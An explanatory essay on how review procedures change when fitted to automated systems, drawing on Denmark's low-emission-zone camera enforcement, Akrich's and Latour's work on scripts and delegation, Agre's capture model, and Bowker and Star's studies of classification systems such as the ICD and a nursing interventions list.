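# When Oversight Procedures Are Reshaped to Fit What Automated Systems Can Process

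## What it means to fit a review procedure to a machine

An oversight procedure is a set way of checking cases against criteria. Auditors use one to examine a company's accounts, as do insurers reviewing claims, banks deciding on loans and moderators deciding whether posts stay up. In many of these fields, software now does part of the checking. It requires inputs in a particular form, and organisations that adopt it often rearrange the procedure to supply them. Sometimes they change only the paperwork, but sometimes they change the criteria a case must meet to pass. Here, "reshaping" means changing the criteria because an automated system can process the new version more easily.

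### Denmark's low-emission zones

Denmark's low-emission zones are a small, well-documented case. The country's five largest urban municipalities set them up between 2008 and 2010, and older diesel vehicles may enter only with a particulate filter, which removes soot from the exhaust. Until 2020 the rules covered lorries and buses over 3.5 tonnes. These vehicles had to meet Euro IV, an EU emission norm for new vehicles, or carry a retrofitted filter, and they had to display a windscreen sticker issued by an inspection firm. At roadside stops, police checked the sticker, the vehicle's Euro norm and whether anyone had altered the exhaust-cleaning equipment. According to *Lov om ændring af lov om miljøbeskyttelse* (Folketinget, 2020), the Danish parliament's bill that brought cameras into the zones, this enforcement led to about 300 fine cases in twelve years.

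Under the new system, cameras on some approach roads and a few mobile cameras inside the zones read number plates, and software checks each plate against the national vehicle register. If the vehicle complies, the system deletes the image within seconds. If it doesn't, Sund & Bælt, the state-owned company that runs Denmark's big toll bridges, prepares a case, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency approves it, and the fine goes to the owner's digital mailbox.

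The Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) presents the zones as a model of Denmark's policy of drafting laws so that computers can help to administer them. In the agency's account, the cameras check age and filter, and the owner is liable unless the driver accepts responsibility. The two bills behind the scheme show that the vehicle requirements changed, though this account could suggest otherwise. They also show that the law did not shift liability from driver to owner to suit a register that lists owners but not who was driving.

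In the notes to Folketinget's *Lov om ændring af lov om miljøbeskyttelse* (2019), an earlier bill amending the same environmental protection act, the Ministry of Environment and Food explained why it was replacing the Euro norm with the date of first registration in the vehicle requirements. It wanted to be able to digitise enforcement, and the registration date in the vehicle register is reliable and easy to communicate, whereas the Euro norm entry may contain errors. From July 2020, therefore, lorries first registered before 1 October 2009, the day Euro V took effect, needed a filter to enter. The ministry expected this to let in slightly more vehicles than a rule based on the norms, with a minimal effect on air quality.

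A net figure of that kind hides movement in both directions. Manufacturers start building to a new norm before it becomes compulsory, and EU law lets them sell a limited stock of old-norm vehicles for about a year afterwards. A haulier who bought a Euro V lorry in 2008 had a cleaner vehicle than the law then required, and it failed the date test. A leftover Euro IV lorry registered early in 2010 passed. Vehicles like these are the changed cases, the ones that the old and the new criterion would decide differently. (The 2019 law also tightened the standard, so the fair comparison is between the date rule and a rule demanding Euro V, and not with the Euro IV rule that went before.)

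Hauliers' organisations complained about the early Euro V lorries, and the ministry gave way. Folketinget's 2020 bill brought the Euro norm back as an exception to the rule that had replaced it. Until 1 January 2022, lorries and buses that met Euro V were let in whatever their date, about 900 vehicles by the ministry's estimate. The bill also moved the cut-off date for the next stage from January 2014 to January 2015, to catch leftover vehicles sold without filters.

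Miljø- og Fødevareministeriet's *Høringsnotat over lovforslag om digital håndhævelse af miljøzoner inklusiv ministerielle svar* (2020), the ministry's published replies to its consultation, shows that some trade bodies wanted more than an exception. They asked the ministry to keep the norm as the basis of the requirements, and the motorists' association FDM argued that the norm should also determine the requirements for vans. The ministry replied that digitisation needs secure register data and that the first registration date is the most secure item in the register. The Danish green transition council, Rådet for Grøn Omstilling, pointed out that other laws, such as the annual car tax, already regulate by registration year. It also thought the ministry should drop the exemption for the 900 vehicles, since the zones were meant to get filters onto Euro IV and V lorries as fast as possible.

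Owners were already liable for breaches under the old rules, at least for lorries and buses. The owner, or the registered long-term user, paid 15,000 kroner for a missing filter, and the driver paid 5,000 kroner for a missing sticker. Miljø- og Fødevareministeriet was inconsistent about whether the owner had to be at fault. In its consultation replies it called the existing liability purely strict, meaning that fault did not matter, but in the notes to the 2020 bill it wrote that the ordinary condition of intent or negligence applied. The notes are probably right, because the bill's new section expressly sets that condition aside, which would have been pointless if it had not applied.

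Under the 2020 law, the owner is liable even if they were neither driving nor careless, but only when a camera detects the breach and nobody stops the vehicle. The owner is not liable if the vehicle was stolen or if someone else admits within 30 days to having driven it. A lorry driver who comes forward pays 5,000 kroner, where the owner would have paid 12,500. Fines from police stops still follow the older rules. The consultation draft, which Folketinget has published, would have applied no-fault liability to every breach, however the authorities found it.

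One reason for the change was the cost of proving who had driven in thousands of cases. Another was the use of vans, which entered the scheme in 2020 and make up most of the vehicles it affects. Under the ordinary rules, a business is liable for commercial driving and the driver for private driving. Many vans are used for both, and a photograph of a number plate does not show whether a trip was private or commercial. The ministry wrote that without no-fault liability, each van case would have needed further investigation before anyone could send a fine. The new rule made the type of trip irrelevant in camera cases, so nobody had to find a way to detect it.

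### Purpose, criterion, evidence, decision

It helps to distinguish four parts of the procedure. The purpose of the zones is to reduce the soot that people in cities breathe. The criterion is the condition a case must meet, here a filter or a recent enough registration. The evidence is what the reviewer relies on to show that the case meets the criterion, which used to be a sticker and is now an entry in a register. The decision covers both the outcome and who may reach it. In Denmark an official approves each fine, and a case with doubtful proof goes to the police.

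In everyday work, officials don't need to distinguish evidence from criterion, since they treat a filter as present if the register records one. A Danish court had to distinguish them. On 2 December 2020, a camera in Copenhagen photographed a Swedish van. The Swedish register showed that the van ran on diesel and was first registered in February 2005, which made a filter compulsory, but it didn't record whether the van had one. The owner had also failed to enter the van in Denmark's online register for foreign vehicles. The prosecutors argued that a missing entry creates a presumption that the filter is missing, and that a foreign owner who had not registered should pay even if the van did have a filter.

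In *MRF 2024.97* (2024), the district court Retten på Frederiksberg acquitted the van's owner because the offence was driving in the zone without a filter, and nobody had proved that the van lacked one. A commentary published with the judgment calls it a ruling of principle and concludes that the authorities can hardly enforce the filter rule against foreign vehicles whose home registers do not record filters. Two months later, Miljøministeriet (2024), the environment ministry, told parliament that it was considering whether the law needed changing.

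The commentary also notes that the prosecutors had an easier charge available. Failing to enter an older foreign vehicle in the online register is a separate offence, with a fine of 1,000 kroner. The ministry proposed this duty so that the automatic system could sort out such vehicles, and it does not directly improve air quality. A van with a good filter still breaches the duty if it is not in the register, so a piece of evidence has become a criterion in its own right.

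### Rules, standards and what a machine can read

Criteria differ in how much judgement they leave to the person applying them. A rule, such as "first registered on or after 1 October 2009", fixes the condition in advance, so applying it takes little judgement. An open standard describes the relevant circumstances loosely and leaves the reviewer to decide what falls under them. Danish law, for example, allows the minister to waive the filter requirement "in special cases". Discretion is the reviewer's authority to weigh the facts of a case where the rule does not settle the answer. An official has discretion when deciding whether a particular crane lorry is special enough for a waiver.

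A single procedure can contain all of these. The legislative history of the waiver mentions safety problems, technical impossibility and any other reason that deserves recognition, which is a very open standard. In Retten på Frederiksberg's *MRF 2023.45* (2023), a law firm with a van from 2000 argued in court that it was entitled to a temporary waiver, and lost. The agency's staff decide on waivers without any camera and enter the result in a database, and the software then skips any vehicle with a waiver. The ministry wanted the fines, by contrast, to be set in advance so that officials would have nothing to assess, although a court may still depart from those amounts.

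A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the criterion is about, as the registration date stands in for the soot a lorry emits. The Euro norm was already a proxy before the cameras arrived, since it records the limits a type of vehicle had to meet when new rather than what a particular lorry emits at the roadside. The registration date is a proxy for the norm, so it is one step further from the soot. Newer parts of the scheme work similarly. According to *Answers about filter*, a page on the zones' official website, miljoezoner.dk, a diesel passenger car must have a particulate filter, and it meets that requirement if it is at least Euro 5 or has one fitted.

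Information is machine-legible when a given automated system can process it reliably without human interpretation. The registration date in the Danish register was machine-legible for the cameras' purposes. The Euro norm was also stored digitally in that register, but the ministry judged it too error-prone to base fines on. Whether information is machine-legible therefore depends on the system and the quality of its data, not just on digital storage. A mechanic could have settled the question about the Swedish van's filter by looking underneath.

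### Changing the evidence or changing the criterion

A review procedure can be automated without changing its criterion. In the notes to the 2019 bill, the ministry considered adding a field to the vehicle register where inspection firms would record their approvals and the agency its waivers, so that one lookup would show whether a vehicle could enter a zone. The proof would have moved from a sticker on the windscreen to a database, but a vehicle would have needed the same qualities as before. This would have avoided the need for a more elaborate set of stickers to match the new requirements. The ministry estimated that those stickers could take up to a year and a half to develop and roll out, and every owner of a compliant vehicle would have had to get one.

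Changing the evidence has its own drawbacks. A plate reading does not show that someone has tampered with the exhaust system, which a police officer at the roadside might have noticed. Trade bodies also worried that gaps in the register would lead to unjustified fines. The ministry replied that owners share responsibility for keeping their entries correct and can easily look them up. Still, such mistakes can be corrected. An owner whose filter was never recorded can object, send in the documents and win, because the vehicle met the criterion all along.

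The haulier with the early Euro V lorry had no such remedy. The lorry failed even though every entry in the register was correct. Because the criterion itself had changed, the haulier had no error to object to and could only try to get the law changed or ask for a waiver. A change of criterion therefore deserves separate attention, because better data and more careful officials will reduce mistakes of evidence but won't help people whose outcomes changed with the criterion.

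A changed criterion is not necessarily a worse one. The date rule shut out some clean lorries, but it also gave owners a test they could check themselves in a public register. Enforcement that had produced some 25 cases a year could now reach a large share of the traffic, which matters for a rule about air quality. Another adjustment favours owners outright. Several cameras may photograph the same vehicle in one day, and it can be hard to tell whether it made one trip or several, so the law counts all sightings within 24 hours as a single breach. An owner who drove into the zone twice in that time pays once. This seems to do little harm, and lawmakers might well choose the same rule without cameras.

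The ministry gave its reasons in print, and trade bodies objected in writing before Folketinget passed the second bill on 4 June 2020. So none of this was drift, meaning reshaping that nobody with authority over the procedure decided on its merits. Other procedures raise the same questions: whether the criterion changed or only the evidence, who decided on the change and why, and which cases now come out differently. Fitting a procedure to a machine may make it better, worse or merely different, and the difference shows in the cases whose outcomes changed.

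## How a technical design prescribes what people do

Denmark changed the rules for its low-emission zones through bills that hauliers could read and oppose. A procedure can also change through the equipment people use to carry it out. People adjust what they do when a form has boxes for some facts and not others, or when a device works only if they take the steps in a certain order. Researchers in science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society influence each other, worked out how this happens by studying lamps, doors and keys, and much of what they found also applies to software.

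### Akrich's script

The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich set out the idea of a script in her chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). She argued that designers always assume their users have certain skills, motives and habits, and build the product accordingly. The script is the set of roles and actions that they build in. Like actors with a film script, users may play their roles differently or not take them up at all.

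Her most detailed example is a solar lighting kit that French manufacturers made for developing countries, with a panel, a storage battery and a fluorescent lamp. It sounded simple when the designers described it to her, but in Africa she found people struggling with it. The wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs, so the kit was hard to fit to rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capital did not stock the right tubes or the watertight batteries. The only switch was on the lamp, which was usually out of reach. The contractor forbade users to call a local electrician when something broke, and promised to visit twice a year instead.

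The designers chose direct current because it was cheaper, since converting it to alternating current would have used up much of the power. But a local electrician used to alternating current might have connected the poles the wrong way round and damaged the equipment. The designers limited the length of the wires because longer ones would have lost power. They sealed the batteries and used unusual plugs to keep people from tampering, and they left out a separate switch because it would have given people another way into the circuit.

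Above all, the kit had to work, and it had to satisfy the manufacturers' client, not the people who lived with it. According to Akrich (1987), *Comment décrire les objets techniques?*, an earlier French version of the chapter, the client was AFME, a French government agency that promoted new energy sources and gave the kits to other countries.

The designers also had to stop users from draining the battery. They could have supplied a meter, but they doubted that people would ration their own electricity to protect the battery. A larger system would have been expensive, so they installed a regulator that cut off the current whenever the charge fell too low. Together, these choices allowed only for what Akrich calls a docile user. They also unintentionally excluded the technicians and traders who would normally have kept such equipment running.

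Akrich uses the term inscription for what designers do when they turn their assumptions about users into physical features. Prescription is what those features then allow people to do or stop them from doing. In de-scription, an analyst puts the features back into words so that others can examine the assumptions. A glossary that she wrote with the sociologist Bruno Latour for Bijker and Law illustrates the terms with hotel keys. A manager wants guests to leave their keys at the desk. A spoken request works on some guests and a written notice on a few more, so the manager finally attaches a heavy metal weight to each key. The manager has inscribed the request in the weight, and an analyst can recover it by de-scribing the weight.

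De-scription is difficult while everything runs smoothly. Akrich had not noticed the plugs or the missing switch until she saw people trying to cope with them. She therefore recommends studying breakdowns, disputes, manuals and contracts, or equipment that has moved to a country its designers did not know well.

### Handing tasks over to things

Latour, in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, another chapter of the same book, starts from a task and looks at who or what performs it. His example is a door in Paris that visitors left open in winter. The owners could try to train every visitor, which is hopeless, or pay a porter, who is expensive and may wander off. A strong spring is cheap, but it slams the door, so visitors have to learn to get through quickly. A hydraulic closer stores energy from each person who pushes the door open and uses it to shut the door slowly. But Latour's little nephews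 and his grandmother could not push hard enough to get in unaided, and people carrying parcels had trouble too.

Latour uses the term delegation for handing a job, such as closing a door, to another person or a device. Each way of getting the door closed makes different demands on the people who pass through. To work out what a device does, he suggests imagining the work people would have to do without it. A required field on an electronic form, for instance, replaces a supervisor who reads each report and sends back the incomplete ones, although the supervisor could have accepted a blank with a good explanation.

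Latour's analysis doesn't depend on his habit of describing machines as workers with duties and morals. People made the door-closer and other people chose to install it, but a child who can't open the door is still stuck.

Delegation can also divide a job. Akrich (1991), in *L'analyse socio-technique*, describes an inventor who was designing a solar-powered television for African villages, where technicians were scarce. The inventor put the electronics into half a dozen sealed boxes, each with its own colour and plug shape. A travelling technician would swap the boxes one at a time until the set worked, then take the faulty one to a central workshop. The plan split the repair into two jobs, and the travelling technician's job required very little knowledge of electronics. Software can divide a review in a similar way, with a person collecting the facts and a program applying the criterion.

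### Affordances, rules and determinism

An affordance is a use that an object offers, or seems to offer, to someone. Brey (2005) reports in *Artifacts as Social Agents* that the anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger treated affordances as uses that people perceive in a thing, so a cup may be for drinking, showing good taste or holding the parts of a model aeroplane. The cup's designers need not have planned for that last use. A script, by contrast, includes the designers' assumptions about who will use the object and how. A comment box on an inspection form affords pasting in last year's text, but that use is unlikely to be part of the script.

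People can read a written rule, dispute it, or break it and take the consequences. Designers can also build the same demand into a device. Latour describes a car that flashes a red light and then sounds an unbearable alarm until the driver fastens the seat belt. Engineers could go further and connect the belt to the ignition, so that the car won't start until the belt is fastened. The law stays the same, but each step leaves the driver less choice about whether to obey.

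People applying a written rule can make an obvious exception on the spot, but when a rule is built into a design, the designers have to foresee the exception. An ambulance driver in a hurry, for example, can ignore a speed limit sign but has to slow down for a speed bump.

Akrich rejects both technological determinism, the view that a technology by itself determines what people do, and the opposite view, that objects offer no resistance and only people count. In Côte d'Ivoire, the authorities made electricity conditional on a village dividing its land permanently into private plots and public space. Until then, elders had allotted shared land to villagers as they needed it. The villagers had to agree to this change first, and they could have refused. They wanted electricity, and they could also hope for better teachers and health care once they had it.

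Brey writes that physical objects "rarely force behavior" in the sense of moving someone's arm. Instead, people act on shared ideas of what a thing is and what it is for. An inspector may stop looking around once the form is full because everyone in the department treats a full form as a complete inspection. The software may have made that idea easier to hold, but it was not the source.

### Agre's capture model

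Any object can contain a script, but a computer program can track an activity only if the activity reaches it in units it can register. The computer scientist Philip Agre built a theory of privacy on this constraint. *Surveillance and capture* contrasts two models. The surveillance model draws on images of secret police and Big Brother watching people, while the capture model describes how organisations rearrange activities so that computers can track them in real time.

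Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divides capture into five stages: analysis, articulation, imposition, instrumentation and elaboration. Suppose a city's fire inspectors check whether guests can get out of guesthouses safely in a fire. Inspectors have always walked round the building, written a page or two and concluded that it is safe or unsafe. The city now wants them to use a tablet.

In the analysis stage, a systems analyst breaks the activity down into things and actions that a database can represent. Agre's example is a library, where the things are patrons and books, and the actions are borrowing, returning and declaring a book missing. For the guesthouses, the analyst reads old reports and lists things such as exits, alarms and defects, and actions such as measuring an exit or logging a defect. The analyst creates no field for a night porter who wedges the fire door open to smoke,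 because he appears in only one report, while exits and alarms appear in nearly all of them.

Articulation means writing a grammar, a formal set of rules that can generate every permitted sequence of actions. In this invented scheme, the inspector opens a visit, enters the width of each exit, marks it clear or blocked, photographs any defect and closes the visit. The program then works out whether the guesthouse passes, which requires a working alarm and exits that are all clear and at least 800 millimetres wide.

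In the next step, which Agre calls imposition, the organisation gets people to work in a way that fits the grammar. A library may put a guard and a theft detector by the door so that nobody leaves with a book they haven't borrowed. The city makes the fields for width and status compulsory and stops accepting written reports. Inspectors who used to start by talking to the night staff now start by measuring the first exit.

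Instrumentation means installing whatever records the activity, such as bar codes and scanners in the library. It may happen long after imposition, but on a tablet the two largely coincide, because tapping "close visit" both ends the visit and records that it has ended. Agre points out that this makes work done entirely on screen easy to capture. Most of a fire inspection happens off screen, however. The tablet records that someone entered 850, but not whether they used a tape measure.

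In the last stage, elaboration, people find uses for the accumulated records. The city can now see which visits are overdue, identify a brand of alarm that keeps failing, and check that every exit on its list has an entry. These tasks were laborious with prose reports. The city can also rank inspectors by speed. Agre expected both good and bad uses.

The tablet changed the criterion for passing an inspection because its program calculates the result. If inspectors still decided whether guests could get out safely, and used the measurements to support their conclusion, only the evidence would have changed. A guesthouse with wide, clear exits now passes even if the way to one of them runs through a kitchen that the owner locks at night. A small old house with a 780-millimetre door fails, although an inspector might well have judged it safe. The head of inspections may have weighed the formula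 carefully, or may have approved the app without considering it.

Agre also considers avoiding the grammar by letting people work as before and having the system infer what it can from rough proxies. He describes a research project in which a public screen showed changing information while a camera tracked the heads of passers-by. The system treated a glance at the screen as a sign of interest in the topic. Wrong guesses did little harm. But people wanted clearer cues about how the system responded so that they could control it, and their head movements began to turn into commands.

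A city could similarly estimate how thorough an inspection was from the time the tablet spent on each floor. That would spare inspectors some typing, but once they found out, they would have a reason to stay longer than they needed to. Compulsory fields give the city more reliable information about what it wants to know, but they take extra work to fill in. Agre warns that designers can ask for so much detail that supplying it takes more work than the records justify.

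### When people work around the design

The main objection to all these ideas is that people often don't do what a design prescribes, so no one can reliably predict behaviour from the design alone. In French Polynesia, users of solar power systems telephoned the electrician whenever the regulator cut off the current while they were watching television. Tired of working in the evenings, the electrician added a fused circuit that let them bypass the regulator until the next morning. Akrich also describes villagers who lengthened the lighting kit's wires to use it in a mosque, which none of the designers had imagined. Latour had his mechanic disconnect the seat-belt sensor. Agre expected some people to balk at entering data and others to use the system superficially.

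Still, an inspector with a compulsory form has less room to work around the design than a villager with a lamp. The Polynesian electrician could reach the wiring and knew how to alter it, but the inspector can't access the part of the program that checks the fields, and a visit that the inspector can't close has no result. On paper, the simplest way to deal with an unsuitable question was to leave it blank or write in the margin, and the tablet allows neither.

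Inspectors can still choose what they type. If an exit leads to a spiral staircase with no obvious width, an inspector may simply enter 800. The program can check that the entry is a number, but not that anyone measured the width. This workaround is harder to spot than a fuse on a wall, because the record looks the same as one based on a real measurement.

Akrich found a similar problem with electricity meters in Côte d'Ivoire. A simple tap could jam one defective type of meter, and the household then got unbilled electricity. Agents could not tell from the reading whether a meter had jammed by itself or someone had jammed it, so the company told them to replace these meters without penalising the owners.

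A workaround can also repair the procedure. An inspector might describe the locked kitchen in the comment box, if the form has one. A manager who reads the comment can order another visit, so the old criterion still has some effect. But the calculated result is still a pass, and the owner gets a certificate if the city sends them out automatically. How much discretion inspectors keep depends on both the form and what happens after they submit it.

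So the objection defeats the claim that a design settles what people will do, but a design can still change a criterion. The guesthouse example shows one way this can happen, from the analyst's list of fields to a formula that decides the case, but not how often it happens in organisations. Akrich chose to study equipment in unfamiliar surroundings because scripts are easiest to see where designers and users are badly matched, so these cases are little evidence of how common bad matches are. Agre reconstructed the logic of systems analysis rather than surveying projects. In their introduction, Bijker and Law describe any general model as a bet that some phenomena matter more than others for a given purpose.

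Measuring how often criteria change would require comparing old and new versions of many procedures. For a single procedure, the changed cases are easier to count. The city could have inspectors judge a few hundred guesthouses the old way, apply the formula to the same buildings and count the buildings where the results differ.

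## How classification systems become infrastructure

The city that gave its fire inspectors tablets could still change the form, since only its own staff use it. Changing it would be much harder if insurers used the form's categories to set premiums, a national office turned them into statistics and a software firm sold the same form to fifty other cities. Adding a field for locked escape routes would then make work for people who don't carry out inspections. Bowker, a historian of science, and Star, a sociologist, argue in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that categories shared by many organisations in this way keep influencing decisions after people have stopped noticing them.

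### Classification, standard and infrastructure

Bowker and Star define a classification system as a set of boxes, real or metaphorical, into which people put things to do some kind of work. Ideally it would follow consistent principles, offer exactly one box for each thing and leave nothing out, but they had never found a working system that did all this. A standard is a set of agreed rules for producing texts or objects, which more than one group follows over a long period. In an earlier paper, *How things (actor-net)work* (1996), they explain that a classification holds descriptions of events, while a standard is a procedure for doing something. A list of causes of death is a classification, and the rules for filling in a death certificate are a standard.

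Infrastructure is what people rely on, without much thought, while they do something else. *The History of Information Infrastructures* (Bowker, 1996) lists five of its properties, which come from work by Star and Karen Ruhleder. Infrastructure sits inside other structures, as disease codes sit inside hospital databases. It is ready to use, so nobody has to reinvent it for each task. It reaches beyond a single site or occasion. People learn it as they join a profession, and it influences the profession's habits and adapts to them.

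Several of these properties make infrastructure hard to see. A clerk who learned the codes in training has no reason to think that somebody chose them, and usually notices them only when something goes wrong. The history of a classification system is also often missing. Bowker reports that officials destroyed records of the negotiations behind the international disease list each time a new edition came out, although some papers survive in archives and participants' filing cabinets.

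Infrastructure is hard to change because other arrangements depend on it. Bowker and Star use an example from the sociologist Howard Becker. Concerts last about three hours, and ticket takers, parking attendants and theatre owners plan around that. A composer can write an eight-hour piece, but performing it would require changing all those plans, which is so much work that it rarely happens. A review criterion can become hard to change in the same way. Someone picks it for a practical reason, others build forms and payments around it, and it stays in use after the original reason no longer applies.

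### A list of diseases and its many users

Their main example is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to record causes of death and, in later editions, illness. In 1891 the International Statistical Institute asked a committee to draw up a common list. The committee's head, Jacques Bertillon, ran the city of Paris's statistical office, and in 1893 he presented a list adapted from the one his office used. Revisions followed about every ten years, and the World Health Organization took over the work after the Second World War.

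The original list had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets then in use. Officials were evidently fitting categories to their recording tools long before they had computers. This wasn't reshaping in the sense used here, though, because there was no earlier international criterion to reshape.

The groups that used the list wanted different things from it. Insurers needed standard names to set payments and estimate risks. Epidemiologists needed consistent names to trace a new disease to a source such as a particular food. Health officials needed counts to decide where to open a tuberculosis clinic. In the United States, hospital payment also came to depend on diagnosis codes. Doctors had to supply the information, and most found death certificates a dull, low-status task with little clinical value. Because successive committees had to satisfy so many interests,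 they classified some diseases by cause and others by the part of the body affected or the test that detects them. Ethics and politics also influenced these choices. As a result, a doctor can code a single disease in more than one way.

Some compromises replaced a difficult question with one that clerks could answer. Deciding whether an infant was stillborn or lived briefly and died raises the question of when life begins, which priests, feminists and medical ethicists have disputed for decades. A statistical committee had to settle the matter for recording purposes, and it used the number of attempted breaths and the infant's weight. Bowker and Star call this "the substitution of precision for validity", a phrase they borrow from two critics of psychiatric diagnosis. Registrars in different places can count the same way, which is valuable, but their consistency can easily be mistaken for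 agreement about when life begins.

Once countries had collected figures for decades, even improvements had drawbacks. According to Bowker, the conference behind the 1938 revision dropped many possible improvements because it wanted statistics to stay comparable and clerks to keep their working habits. Later, the Scandinavian countries put off the ninth revision for several years because they judged that switching wasn't worth it. These decisions were defensible because, when categories change, a rise in recorded deaths may come from the new wording and not from the disease. But the same caution helped to preserve a list that began in Paris and that South African doctors had complained early on had too few tropical diseases.

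The figures could also shift without any change to the list, if doctors reported causes of death more accurately. In 1927 the Netherlands let doctors give the family a tactful diagnosis and send the real one to the statistical service on an anonymous certificate. Recorded deaths from syphilis and suicide in Amsterdam rose considerably, while those from benign tumours and secondary conditions such as peritonitis fell.

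### Leftovers, convergence and torque

Every classification needs residual categories, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", for cases that don't fit anywhere else. The ICD's designers spread these categories through the whole list and allowed none at the top level, so that uncertain cases would not pile up under one disease. Spreading them out also makes it harder to count the cases that don't fit.

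A growing residual category, such as "other", can be a sign that an organisation's categories no longer suit its cases. A small residual category is weaker evidence that the categories fit, since people often choose a nearby named category instead. Bowker and Star cite studies of death certificates which found that doctors favoured certain causes of death, with regional differences. A 1927 manual listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations of simultaneous causes, far more than any busy doctor would consider.

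Sometimes cases change to fit the categories, a process Bowker and Star call convergence. When officials post a notice that a house is condemned, people feel free to wreck it, and its condition soon matches the notice. Guesthouse owners might likewise widen their doors to 800 millimetres once a formula requires it. That could make guests safer, or it could use up money that would have paid for a better alarm. Either way, a comparison made after ten years would show fewer changed cases than one made in the first year, because owners would have altered their buildings to meet the new criterion.

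Convergence can also make a classification hard to test. If hospitals record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments, their records will contain no evidence that a mental illness has other causes. Bowker and Star illustrate convergence with short examples like this and don't measure how common it is. They add that convergence can collapse. When doctors stopped diagnosing hysteria, patients who would once have been grouped under it received many different diagnoses instead.

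In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star use "torque" to describe the strain on people whose lives conflict with the categories assigned to them. Their starkest example is South Africa under apartheid. From 1950 the state assigned people to one of four racial groups, which determined where they could live, work and go to school. Officials claimed a scientific basis for the groups, but many people and families did not fit them. More than 100,000 people formally appealed against their classification, and most of them lost. More accurate classification would not have made apartheid just, so torque can be a sign that a system's purpose is wrong as well as its categories.

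### Making nursing countable

People sometimes want others to classify their work. At the University of Iowa, nursing researchers led by Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek built the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), a list of what nurses do. The first version had 336 interventions, including "cough enhancement" and humour, each with a label, a definition, a set of activities and background reading.

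Nurses had good reason to want a list that gave each of their interventions a code. *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, describes how some hospitals took nurses' notes out of the main record after a patient went home and later destroyed them. Accounts often included nursing in the price of the room, to which one nurse objected, "I am not a bed!" With these codes, hospitals could work out what nursing cost, researchers could compare its results, and nurses could defend their jobs when a hospital reorganised. But the codes did not guarantee an accurate record. The team introducing the system suspected that some nurses chose from the terms already on the screen instead of searching for the right one.

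The same codes could help a manager cut those jobs. Once a hospital has a list of separate tasks, it can give the ones that look unskilled to lower-paid staff and check how many each nurse completes. Bowker and colleagues treat this as a risk that NIC's designers understood, and they write that the drawbacks of making nursing work visible were still uncertain. Their study is evidence of the dilemma, but it does not show that hospitals later used NIC this way.

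Bowker and Star describe the problem of designing a nursing classification as a balance between comparability, visibility and control. Comparability means a term has the same meaning in every hospital. Visibility means the record includes work people used to overlook. Control is how tightly the scheme prescribes what nurses record and do. Comparability requires fixed terms, so the record leaves out local ways of working, and including them all would make the list too long to use on a busy ward. Fuller descriptions also give managers more to prescribe and check, while vague ones protect nurses' discretion but leave some of their work invisible. If every hospital adapts the scheme freely, the records soon stop being comparable.

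Humour illustrates the difficulty. NIC breaks it down into fifteen activities, such as finding out what kind of humour the patient appreciates. But a nurse may joke throughout a shift while doing other things, so there is no clear start or end to record. Joking to meet a target is also unlikely to cheer anyone up.

The designers fixed the labels and definitions for all hospitals but let each hospital make modest changes to the activities under them. A record would show that an intervention had taken place, while nurses kept some freedom in how they carried it out. A review form could similarly require a conclusion in standard terms without prescribing how reviewers reach it.

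NIC also had critics within nursing. William Cody objected in 1995 that it standardised the language of one school of thought and shut out the theorists who had given nursing its academic standing. The Iowa team replied that the profession had moved beyond those theorists' models. Bowker and colleagues point out that it is hard to show afterwards what a new classification has left out, because the records contain only what its categories allow. For the same reason, changed cases may be impossible to find later unless an organisation keeps a sample that reviewers judged the old way.

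### The dispute over labelled messages

Nurses in Iowa helped write the categories that described their own work, but a dispute over The Coordinator, an electronic message system for offices, concerned categories that came from someone else. Before sending a message, users labeled it from a short menu, with options such as request or promise, and entered any dates by which someone had to act. If a manager requested a report by Friday, the recipient could promise it, decline or make a counter-offer, and the program tracked the exchange until the manager accepted the finished report. The menu came from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a way of doing things and sorts utterances by what they do.

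Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) that the labels were a means of disciplining staff. She gave the paper at a conference, and a journal published it in 1994 with a reply from one of the program's designers.

Suchman's case is strongest on who chooses the categories. The Coordinator's designers presented requests and promises as universal features of communication. Suchman thought these categories assumed a particular problem in organisations, that people are careless about their commitments and need a system to hold them to account. An employee whose problem is overwork rather than carelessness must still answer in the system's terms, and the answer stays on record. Suchman also drew on studies of conversation, which have found that a speaker's intention can change with the listener's response. "Could you look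 at this?" may turn out to be a request, an invitation or a passing remark, but The Coordinator's users had to choose one before sending it. Her counterexample was the teenage hotrodders whom the sociologist Harvey Sacks discussed in the 1960s. Instead of accepting the category "teenager" from adults, they developed their own elaborate typology of cars and drivers and enforced it among themselves.

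Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied for the designers with the example of his grandfather's small business. His grandfather paid suppliers from his pocket and put customers' money back into it. This worked with an employee or two, but as the business grew he needed systematic records, not least for the tax authorities. A company with 10,000 employees around the world cannot rely on memory and personal acquaintance. Standard bookkeeping restricts how people record transactions, but it also lets strangers make deals and match their accounts. Winograd thought explicit requests and promises could do the same for people's commitments. He didn't claim they captured everything about a conversation, any more than dance notation captures everything about a dance.

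Winograd conceded that explicit labels suit some settings better than others, that the people who do the work have to take part in designing them, and that it is dangerous to believe any set of labels captures all that matters. In his experience, tools with such labels had worked much better for engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory.

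The disagreement then narrowed. In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) explained that she objected only to some people imposing categories on others for the others' improvement, not to categories as such. She had worked from the designers' writings and had not studied the program in use. She also agreed with another commentator, Wanda Orlikowski, that only empirical study can show whom a category system helps and whom it constrains.

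There was little evidence of that kind. The designers reported that software engineering teams had become more productive. Field studies found that users used some parts of The Coordinator and ignored others. Suchman acknowledged that this could count either as a failure or as a sign that the program adapted well to their needs.

A better test would give comparable teams different versions of the program, with no labels, the designers' labels, or labels each team wrote itself. Researchers could then count missed commitments and see whether junior staff declined requests as freely as before, how managers used the records, and how much conversation moved to the telephone. If the designers' labels reduced missed commitments and junior staff could still refuse requests, the comparison with bookkeeping would hold up well. If teams did just as well with their own labels, or with none, imposing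 the designers' labels would be harder to justify. The test should also make teams work with each other, because Winograd's argument implies that a shared standard matters most between teams.

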